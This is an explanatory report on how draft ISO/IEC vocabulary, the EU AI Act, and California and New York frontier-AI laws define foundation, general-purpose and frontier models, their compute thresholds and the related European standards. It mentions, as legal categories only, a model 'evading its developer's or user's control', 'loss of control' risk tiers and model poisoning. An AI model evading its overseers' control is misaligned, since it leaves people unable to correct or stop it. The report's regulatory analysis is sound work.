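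The spam filter is also hard to classify if its maker built it from a foundation model. Suppose a company trains BERT further so that it only sorts e-mail. The result has one task, but another company could adapt it again, perhaps nearly as easily as the original. The draft has no rule for when an adapted copy stops being a foundation model. Whether the copy still counts as one hardly matters for a spam filter, but it could determine whether a developer's duties also apply to a company that fine-tunes a leading model and republishes the weights.

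### When the amendment can be cited

The standards catalogue Genorma lists the project as registered on 27 October 2023. In April 2024, SC 42 extended the project's timeframe to 36 months, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The new targets were 26 October 2025 for consultation on a committee draft and 26 October 2026 for publication. At the same meeting, SC 42 supported a request to make the amendment available free of charge, like the base standard.

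The work was ahead of this plan for a while. Voting on the draft ran from 25 August to 17 November 2025, opening two months before the target date for the earlier consultation. CEN voted in parallel, so the European edition should have the same text.

The amendment reached stage 40.60, "Close of voting", on 18 November 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the ISO/IEC project. ISO's list still had it at that stage in June 2026, seven months later. Neither entry includes the result of the vote or a revised text.

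The European catalogue gives a publication date of 17 March 2027 for ISO/IEC's amendment, nearly five months after SC 42's target. The catalogue's date is exactly 16 months after the vote closed and is the same for the companion amendment described below, so it looks more like the result of a standard planning interval than a forecast for this text.

The October 2026 target has passed, so anyone citing the amendment in December 2026 should first check its stage in ISO's catalogue, where 60.60 means published. Until it reaches that stage, the August 2025 wording is only a draft and, under the notice on its cover, may not be called an International Standard. Once the amendment is published, anyone quoting the draft should check the wording against the final text, because the vote also invited comments and the committee may have changed the definitions in response. The definition of "foundation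 model" is an obvious candidate for change because it depends so heavily on the words "readily" and "wide".

A committee preparing a standard can copy the draft definition into the standard's clause 3 in the meantime. It would have to compare its copy with the official definition before publishing, and might prefer its own version.

### The companion standard and the second amendment

ISO/IEC 23053 describes how AI systems based on machine learning are structured. Its draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), is five pages long and also covers generative AI. SC 42 gave it the same publication target as the vocabulary amendment and put both to a vote on the same dates. In June 2026 both amendments were at the same stage.

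The two texts depend on each other. The vocabulary draft refers readers to ISO/IEC 23053 for more on self-supervised learning and on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates samples and another is trained to detect them. A committee that wants to use "foundation model" should therefore also check the companion, in case it describes such models differently. Its free preview ends in the foreword, so this check also requires the full draft.

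A second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 is at a much earlier stage. ISO/IEC registered it on 26 October 2025, two days after an SC 42 plenary in Sydney ended (20–24 October, according to Standards Australia's *ISO/IEC JTC1/SC42 Artificial Intelligence*). Work on a European adoption through JTC 21 began on 16 December, according to the German entry for ISO/IEC's project. The public entries list the amendment only as "Amendment 2" and don't state its subject.

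The missing subtitle may not mean much, since the first amendment also had none in the April 2024 resolutions and "Generative AI" was added to its title later. ISO/IEC 23053 also has a second amendment, registered on 27 October 2025 according to ISO's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2*, so the subject probably affects both the vocabulary and the machine learning framework, as generative AI did. AI agents are a plausible guess, because ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists data management for agentic AI among SC 42's work for the next 12 months. The hope that Amendment 2 will define frontier models is not a good reason to delay a standard.

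If Amendment 2 also takes 36 months, it will appear in October 2028. ISO/IEC 22989 is due for its regular systematic review in 2027, when national bodies will decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 assigned its vocabulary group to plan an expert review of the 2022 text 18 months before the systematic review. Anyone who wants clause 5.2 rewritten or levels of capability added probably has a better opportunity in the 2027 review than in Amendment 2, whose subject is still unknown.

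## Applying the legal definitions of general-purpose, systemic-risk and frontier models

Unlike ISO/IEC 22989, the laws separate models into levels. The EU AI Act classifies some general-purpose AI models as models "with systemic risk", and California and New York classify some foundation models as frontier models. All three laws use training compute to identify the stronger models. The EU treats compute as evidence of capability, which a developer can dispute. California and New York make compute part of the definition, so applying it doesn't require assessing what the model can do.

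### What makes a model "general-purpose"

The AI Act sets three conditions for a general-purpose AI model in point 63 of its definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The model must display "significant generality", it must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and developers must be able to integrate it into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition introduces self-supervised training on a large amount of data with the words "including where", which makes it an example rather than a condition.

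The word "competently" makes the Act's definition stricter than the draft ISO/IEC definition of "foundation model", which has no performance condition. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure competence, just as ISO's entry for general AI doesn't specify what counts as "satisfactory".

The Act does not define the standalone term "AI model". Recital 97 (in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes AI models as components of AI systems, not systems in themselves. Recitals explain a law and are not binding, but this one is clear enough to distinguish a file of weights from the chatbot that runs it.

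The definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff could therefore argue that the model isn't yet legally a general-purpose AI model. That argument is weaker if staff use the model every day for ordinary work, because such use is hard to describe as prototyping.

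A "general-purpose AI system" (point 66) is a system that is built on a general-purpose AI model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes". The agent product in the test cases qualifies. The airline's refund chatbot is harder to classify because this definition depends on what the system can do, whereas ISO's "narrow AI" depends on its focus. If customers can easily get the chatbot to write code, it can arguably serve a variety of purposes, whatever the airline intended.

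### How the Act gets from capability to risk

The Act ties risk to capability through two definitions. "High-impact capabilities" (point 64) are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. "Systemic risk" (point 65) is a risk specific to those high-impact capabilities. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

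Both terms are relative to the best models of the day. In a Q&A, the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact.

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Classification depends on capability, usually judged by compute, and doesn't require anyone to show that the particular model is dangerous.

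For its own decisions, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the Act's annex:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
- the training compute, or substitutes such as estimated cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, for example text to image or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
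- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

The criteria for reach and users fit poorly with the definition of systemic risk. A cheap, mediocre model could have 10,000 business customers in Europe, and the Commission could cite that reach as an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Yet point 65 limits systemic risk to risks specific to such capabilities. The provider could reasonably object, although the words "capabilities or an impact" in Article 51 support the Commission.

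The reference to biological sequences has limited use for biosecurity because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission can't use this article to designate a model that only predicts protein structures, however much its predictions might help someone design a toxin.

### What the 2026 amendments left alone

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the definitions above, Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged. In the definitions article, it only reworded "safety component" and added two categories of smaller company. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only a paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

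The 10²⁵ threshold is also unchanged. It still appeared in the copy of Article 51 that the Commission displayed in late November 2026, which was from the consolidated text of 27 July. The article requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, using a form of secondary legislation called a delegated act. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object before such an act takes effect, so companies should have advance notice of a new threshold.

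The amending regulation adds the terms "generative AI" and "agentic AI", which the Act does not define. They appear in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of AI that an outside conformity assessor may apply to examine. One code covers generative AI systems, "including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". Another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The agent product seems to belong under the first code because of its model, which should exclude it from the second, even though the second mentions agentic AI.

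### The Commission's marker at 10²³

Article 3 sets no training-compute threshold for ordinary general-purpose models. The European Commission set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations began to apply. A model meets the Commission's indicative criterion if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

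Summaries of the guidelines differ on how firm the marker is. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) treats it as a definition, while PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the guidelines' phrase "indicative criterion". The second description is better because guidelines can't replace a definition in the Act. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that only transcribes speech produces text, but it shouldn't count as general-purpose because it has only one task.

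The marker still matters in practice because the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, even though they are not binding (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*).

### Working out which side a model is on

Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate uses the number of active parameters.

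The 8-billion and 405-billion examples below are about the size of two models in Meta's Llama 3.1 family.

| Model | Estimated compute | Result in the EU | Result in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | Below the guidelines' marker, though it may still meet the Act's definition | Not a frontier model |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | General-purpose AI model; no presumption of high-impact capabilities | Not a frontier model |
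| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk, unless the provider successfully disputes it | Not a frontier model |

The 7-billion-parameter model is hard to classify because it is only 16% short of 10²³, and about 400 billion more training tokens would take it over. Recital 98 also supports counting it as general-purpose. Under the recital, as quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale" should count as significantly general. A model with exactly a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³, so a model can easily meet the recital's description but fall below the guidelines' threshold.

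The Act's definition determines whether a model is general-purpose, and a model that can write, translate, summarise and code probably meets it. The provider of such a model is unlikely to face enforcement while the Commission follows its own guidelines, but a standards writer shouldn't treat 10²³ FLOP as the legal boundary.

The formula covers only one training run, but under Recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative compute includes all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 200 billion of the small model's 2 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 2.8 × 10²² and brings the total to 1.12 × 10²³. Recital 111 concerns the 10²⁵ threshold, but if the Commission counts the same way at the lower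 marker, the small model is over it.

### Disputing the result

According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. The second trigger can apply during training, since a developer that has planned its data and model size can calculate the total in advance. This fits poorly with the exclusion for models in development, which on a literal reading are not yet general-purpose AI models.

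The provider can use its training records to dispute the count, or it can accept the count and dispute the capability. The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the natural evidence is the model's benchmark results alongside those of the current leaders. Article 51 refers to "indicators and benchmarks", and Annex XIII refers to the number of tasks a model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones and its autonomy. A company that released a new model in late 2026 with the compute and abilities of the 405-billion-parameter example would have a good case, because the leading models are now so much more capable.

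Article 52 also lets a provider argue that a model with high-impact capabilities "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must submit "sufficiently substantiated" arguments with its notification. Few models seem likely to qualify. An absence of known problems at launch would be weak evidence because, according to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after it reaches the market.

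Under Recital 111, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model that the Commission has designated by its own decision. For models above the compute threshold, the more obvious remedy is to raise the threshold.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers "foundation models", meaning models trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train, counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

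The 405-billion-parameter example reaches 38% of that threshold and would need about 41 trillion training tokens to become a frontier model. The states also count integer operations, which the EU's definition of a floating-point operation omits. A developer that did much of its training in integer arithmetic could therefore stay below the EU threshold with the same total number of operations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The codified law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), will take effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions of foundation model and frontier model closely follow California's.

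Both states define a frontier model by how much compute it used, regardless of whether it is dangerous. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill, separately defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

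Both states add a further tier for "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's original act based this tier on compute as well, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford compliance, but it has little to do with what a model can do. A laboratory with plenty of investment but no product to sell could therefore train the most capable model in the world and owe only the lighter duties.

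### The definitions and duties compared

The state rows give the duties in New York's text. California's duties are broadly similar. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists published safety frameworks, transparency reports, shared risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

| Legal term | What sets the boundary | Duties it triggers |
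|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model (EU) | Significant generality and competence at a wide range of tasks; the guidelines' marker is 10²³ operations plus certain outputs | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | All of the above, plus model evaluation and adversarial testing, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity |
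| General-purpose AI system (EU) | Built on a general-purpose AI model and able to serve a variety of purposes | None of the model provider's duties; the Act's rules for AI systems apply |
| Foundation model (California, New York) | Broad training data, design for generality, and adaptability | None |
| Frontier model (California, New York) | A foundation model above 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report at release, reports of critical safety incidents, and no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
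| Large frontier developer (California, New York) | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | All the frontier duties, plus a published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and regular reports to the state on risks from internal use |

EU law requires providers to test for dangerous capabilities only if their model poses systemic risk. In *General-purpose AI models*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, includes making models "trustworthy and safe" among the duties for what it calls "normal" models. Article 53, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, contains no such general duty. It has a much less demanding requirement that providers document their testing and evaluation results.

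The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has even fewer obligations if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. It then needs only the copyright policy and the training summary. The licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute the model, so making the weights downloadable is not enough. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

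New York gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. Large developers must also describe in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, so SC 42 documents could enter the law that way without any state adopting their definitions.

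The amending bill penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. It defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "large frontier model". The term presumably means a frontier model of a large developer, but a defendant could dispute that reading.

### Who answers for the agent product

The spam filter meets none of the definitions in the table, and neither does the protein-structure model if it only predicts shapes. The leading model of 2026 presumably meets all the definitions for models, although developers rarely publish how much compute they use. The laws differ more on the agent product.

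The AI Act distinguishes a product from the model it uses. The model's developer must meet the obligations for general-purpose models. The product's seller is a "downstream provider" (point 68), a company that integrates a model into an AI system.

The state laws distinguish less clearly between models and systems. *California SB 53* (2025) and New York's law both define an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system". Other texts define an AI system in similar words, so the agent product could itself be an "artificial intelligence model" in both states.

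New York's definition of a "frontier developer" avoids the worst of the confusion. It covers a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The agent's seller has not trained a model, so it has no obligations under the act. The definition also excludes a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with a small amount of compute, even though the resulting model's compute total includes the original training run.

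In the EU, who sells the agent now also affects who supervises it. Since the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive authority over most AI systems that a general-purpose model's provider, or another company in the same group, builds on that model. If the developer of the leading model sells the agent itself, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated company sells it, a national authority will usually supervise the agent, while the AI Office still supervises the model.

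## Finding general-purpose models in the European AI Act standards

The AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, but the European standards for the Act cover high-risk AI systems. The Act classes systems as high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, or because they are safety components in regulated products. A general-purpose model can appear in such a standard as a component that the system's provider has bought. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for the models themselves.

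### Four places to look

To find out whether a harmonised standard covers general-purpose models, read these in order. The first two are usually free.

1. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC. It sets the limits of the work, because the Commission checks each finished standard against it before citing the standard in the Official Journal.
2. The scope clause, which catalogues often reproduce. Look for what the standard applies to: a system, a model, or the company behind one of them.
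3. The terms clause, normally clause 3. An entry for "general-purpose AI model" shows that the drafters needed the term somewhere, but not what they did with it.
4. Annex Z, which matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law. The presumption of conformity extends only to requirements that the standard covers. For general-purpose models, the articles to look for are 53 and 55 of the AI Act.

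A standard's definition of "general-purpose AI model" can mislead readers if it has no matching row in Annex Z. Suppose the standard also requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the documentation that came with any such model. That duty falls on the system's provider, for whom the model is only a bought-in component, and Annex Z would match it to Article 17, on quality management. To regulate the model itself, the standard would need a requirement for the model's developer and a row for Article 53 or 55.

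### The request is about systems

The European Commission made its first standardisation request, M/593, in May 2023. In June 2025 it replaced that request with M/613, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment, but it repeals the 2023 decision.

M/613 lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All ten concern AI systems or their providers, and the decision's title limits it to high-risk systems. The standards must supply technical detail for Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, but not for Articles 53 and 55. The phrase "general-purpose" appears nowhere in the decision or its annexes. The drafters must also take account of Chapters I, IV and IX of the Act "in particular", but the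 instruction does not mention Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models.

The omission goes back to 2023, when the Commission was working from its own 2021 proposal. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). That chapter was law by the time the Commission replaced the request, but the Commission decided that the scope of the standards "should be the same" as before.

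The request defines "accuracy" as the capability of an AI system "to perform the task for which it has been designed", which fits general-purpose models badly. A system for ranking job applicants has such a task, but the general-purpose model inside it does not, because the model's developer left the choice of tasks to customers. Tests under a standard that follows this definition will measure how well the system ranks applicants, and the model's ability to write malicious code won't affect the result. The risk management standard could still cover that ability, since Article 9 requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only as a risk of one product in one use. The request does not tie stricter duties to a model's level of capability.

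### Which definitions take priority

Under the request, JTC 21's terminology should build "as much as possible" on international standards, such as SC 42's vocabulary, provided that it is in line with the Act. A harmonised standard may not contradict a definition in the Act. If it defines the same term differently but without contradiction, the foreword and Annex Z must point out the difference, and Annex Z must state that the Act's definition prevails.

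For example, the definition of "AI system" in EN ISO/IEC 22989 probably includes a program that follows hand-written rules. The Act's definition requires the system to infer how to generate its outputs, and a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A JTC 21 standard could use the ISO wording if the two are compatible, but it would have to flag the difference. A company could then apply the standard to a product that the Act doesn't cover, which does no harm. The rule is more useful when the ISO definition is narrower than the Act's, because it stops a company from relying on the ISO wording to argue that its product is outside the Act.

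The Act doesn't define "foundation model", so JTC 21 could borrow SC 42's definition once the generative AI amendment is final, as long as it doesn't undermine the Act's aims. But JTC 21 could not safely treat the term as a synonym for "general-purpose AI model", because SC 42's draft definition is broader.

The Commission also wants all the standards to use common terms and to avoid chains in which one standard cites a second that cites a third. These goals conflict slightly, because the easiest way to share terms is to cite one vocabulary, while the easiest way to avoid chains is to copy the definitions into each standard. The drafts have long terms clauses, which suggests that many definitions were copied. If so, a new entry in EN ISO/IEC 22989 will not appear in these standards until JTC 21 revises them.

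### EN 18286, the first standard to get through

EN 18286:2026 specifies a quality management system for AI Act purposes and is the first of the requested standards to take legal effect. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

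CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for "organizations that provide AI systems". The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) says it is primarily for those that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. A company that only develops a general-purpose model could follow EN 18286 voluntarily and might be better organised as a result, but it would not be presumed to meet Article 53 or 55.

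The terms clause is harder to check because the public contents lists are from the draft, and the final text may differ. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft, terms on management systems take up about six pages and "Terms relating to the AI Act" about one. The Slovenian edition, CEN-CENELEC's *oSIST prEN 18286:2026* (2026), lists two more groups, on AI systems and on risk management. None of the four headings refers to models. One page can hold only a handful of the Act's roughly 70 definitions, and a quality management standard probably needs "provider" and "intended purpose" more than "general-purpose AI model".

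Judging by its heading, one group of entries probably comes from the Act. The group on AI systems probably comes from EN ISO/IEC 22989, but a contents list isn't enough to confirm that. An entry taken from another standard normally ends with a source line in square brackets, so anyone with the full text can check.

The agent product from the test cases shows how a model can matter without being the regulated object. Suppose its seller markets it for ranking job applicants, which makes it a high-risk system. The seller can use EN 18286 to organise its testing, record-keeping and incident reports. Article 17 also requires measures on security of supply, which presumably cover the model that the seller rents from another company. The standard can require the seller to ask what data went into the model, but it can't oblige the developer to provide that information. The developer's duty to inform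 companies that build on its model comes from Article 53, for which there is no harmonised standard.

The other four test cases are outside EN 18286's main target. The spam filter is not high-risk, and the protein-structure model and the two language models are components until someone builds them into a product with a high-risk use.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 although ISO and IEC had already published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in organisations, in 2023. The European Commission had considered whether that standard could cover Article 17. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it reported "foundational differences" between the two texts in their concept of risk and the purpose of their management systems.

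The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the general definition from ISO's management standards, "effect of uncertainty". That effect can be good or bad, and a company typically judges it against its own objectives. Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects many older applicants, but its customers are satisfied and nobody complains. The harm to the applicants makes this a serious risk under the Act. A company that considered only its own objectives could rate the risk as minor, although ISO/IEC 42001 separately requires the company to assess the system's impact on people.

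ISO/IEC 42001 omits some of what Article 17 requires, which reflects the difference in purpose. A table comparing the two in *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, lists nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a strategy for regulatory compliance, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does have controls for data management, but BSI marks them as "selectable", whereas Article 17 makes data management compulsory.

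The draft of EN 18286 even uses "quality" to mean compliance with the Act, as Adam Leon Smith pointed out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* when the draft went out for comment. ISO's usual definition, quoted in BSI's slides, is about how well something's characteristics fulfil the requirements of customers and others. A company with a quality certificate under a familiar ISO standard could therefore still lack quality in the EN 18286 sense.

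In its FAQ on standardisation, the European Commission makes the same objection to ISO/IEC 42001, describing its "goals and definitions" as out of line with the Act's requirements. A future European standard for general-purpose models would also have to meet those requirements. SC 42's definition of "foundation model" could serve as a starting point, but a standard that used it to decide who has duties under Article 53 would cover a different set of providers than the Act does.

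### The drafts on risk, trustworthiness and cybersecurity

The JTC 21 secretariat's slides for the member states, published in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), list five foundational standards: quality management, risk management, a trustworthiness framework, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. All the requested standards except EN 18286 were still under development in October 2026.

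The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *oSIST prEN 18228:2026* (2026) suggests that the risk management draft has about 15 pages of terms before its first requirement. The list doesn't give the definitions or their sources. Under the request, "risk" must have the meaning given in the Act, and the standard must cover every element of Article 9, whose duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system. "Systemic risk" belongs to a different chapter of the Act, so even if the 15 pages included the term, it would not relate to any duty under Article 9.

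The cybersecurity draft comes closest to mentioning general-purpose models. Its scope, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, includes model poisoning, meaning attacks on "pre-trained components used in training". This description fits well when a company downloads a language model and fine-tunes it for its own product. It fits less well when the company accesses the model over the internet and never trains it further, because the company then doesn't use the model "in training". Other parts of the scope, such as inputs designed to make a model fail, would still apply to the product. The wording closely follows Article 15 of the Act, so it is weak evidence of how JTC 21 itself thinks about such models.

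The slides give only the title of the trustworthiness framework, but it presumably covers logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, since the secretariat's list has no other foundational standard for those topics.

| Standard | What is public about its terms | How general-purpose models appear |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | The draft had separate groups for management systems, the AI Act, AI systems and risk management | Not as a regulated object; presumably as a supply that the provider has to manage |
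| prEN 18228, risk management | About 15 pages; "risk" must follow the Act | Not as a regulated object; possibly as a source of risk inside a system |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | It has a terms clause; the contents list doesn't show where the definitions come from | As a component, if the provider trains it further |
| Trustworthiness framework | Nothing beyond the request's rules, including its definition of accuracy | Not as a regulated object under the request |

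The entries on regulated objects are fairly reliable even for unfinished drafts, because they follow from the request. The entries on components could change once the text is final.

### The Code of Practice and its private tiers

Article 40 of the Act allows for harmonised standards for general-purpose models and gives models that meet them a presumption of conformity, as it does for high-risk systems. It requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", but standards for the duties on models only "as applicable", which leaves the Commission considerable freedom over timing. Until such a standard exists, developers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

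The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, fills that role. The Commission's FAQ describes codes and harmonised standards as similar practical tools, but adds that only standards give a presumption of conformity. This presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that a company following the standard has broken the law. A developer that follows the Code has good evidence of compliance but does not get this protection.

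The Code uses the definitions in Article 3 of the Act, and a glossary in the Code's safety and security chapter defines additional terms. That chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, so it uses the Act's test of high-impact capabilities.

Within that group, the Code requires levels of capability, which neither ISO/IEC 22989 nor its draft amendment does. Each developer has to define "systemic risk tiers" for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, although a developer may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer also describes which safeguards it would need at each tier.

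Each company defines its own levels, however. One developer might put a model that can find known flaws in ordinary software in its second cyber tier, while another might reserve that tier for models that can break into well-defended networks without help. Both could comply with the Code. A standards writer can't require "additional security for tier 2 models", because "tier 2" has no common meaning.

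Some of the Code's other terms also need explaining. Commitment 8 requires developers to allocate four responsibilities, which it calls risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret that commitment. It concentrates on the measure that contains the four responsibilities, because "the need for clarification is greatest" there.

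### Whether to wait for model standards

According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had issued no request for standards on general-purpose models as of October 2026. The Commission's FAQ doesn't explain why, but the reasons probably include the unchanged scope of the 2025 request and JTC 21's workload. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 their technical boards told JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

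Adding model standards to that workload could have delayed everything further, but the best argument for waiting is that many tests for dangerous capabilities are arguably still experimental. M/613 calls for standards that reflect the state of the art, which it defines as what people in the field accept as good practice, and which need not include research "still in an experimental stage". If a standard adopted a test too early, a developer could pass it after it was outdated and its model would still be presumed to comply with the law, leaving the authorities to prove otherwise. A code without that legal effect does less damage when it goes out of date, and the Commission can have it revised without a ballot of national standards bodies.

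The main argument against waiting is that standards take a long time. Almost three years and five months passed between the first request and the citation of EN 18286, which covers one of ten subjects. At the same pace, a request in January 2027 would produce its first usable standard around June 2030. Until then, a developer that rejects the Code, as Meta did when it appeared, has no agreed European text to follow. Companies that build high-risk products will have detailed standards for their own work but none for the information they need from the model's developer.

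Both arguments can be right because they are about different things. It makes sense to hold back a standard that fixes particular tests. But a request limited to terms and formats for documentation could go out now, since those change more slowly. Agreed definitions of a few capability levels would also make the companies' tiers comparable, even if the tests for each level stayed in the Code.

M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission will probably need to extend or replace it if the remaining standards are late again. The Commission could then decide whether to cover general-purpose models. If it did, the new decision's list of articles would have to include Article 53 or 55.

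### Getting hold of the texts

Checking a draft's definitions can be difficult. All ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which refers readers to their national standards bodies. Drafts become available during the public enquiry, when anyone can comment, but the terms of access vary by country. The Dutch body, NEN (2025), let anyone with a free account view the draft of EN 18286. The German body, DIN, sold the same 55-page draft for €143.40 and has since withdrawn it (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The cheapest way to read a draft is therefore to check several national bodies during the enquiry.

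A standard's legal position changes when the Official Journal cites it. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose these standards. EN 18286 has been a harmonised standard since October 2026, so a reader in the EU has good grounds to request a copy from the Commission under the rules on access to documents. The Commission considers that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law, and that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

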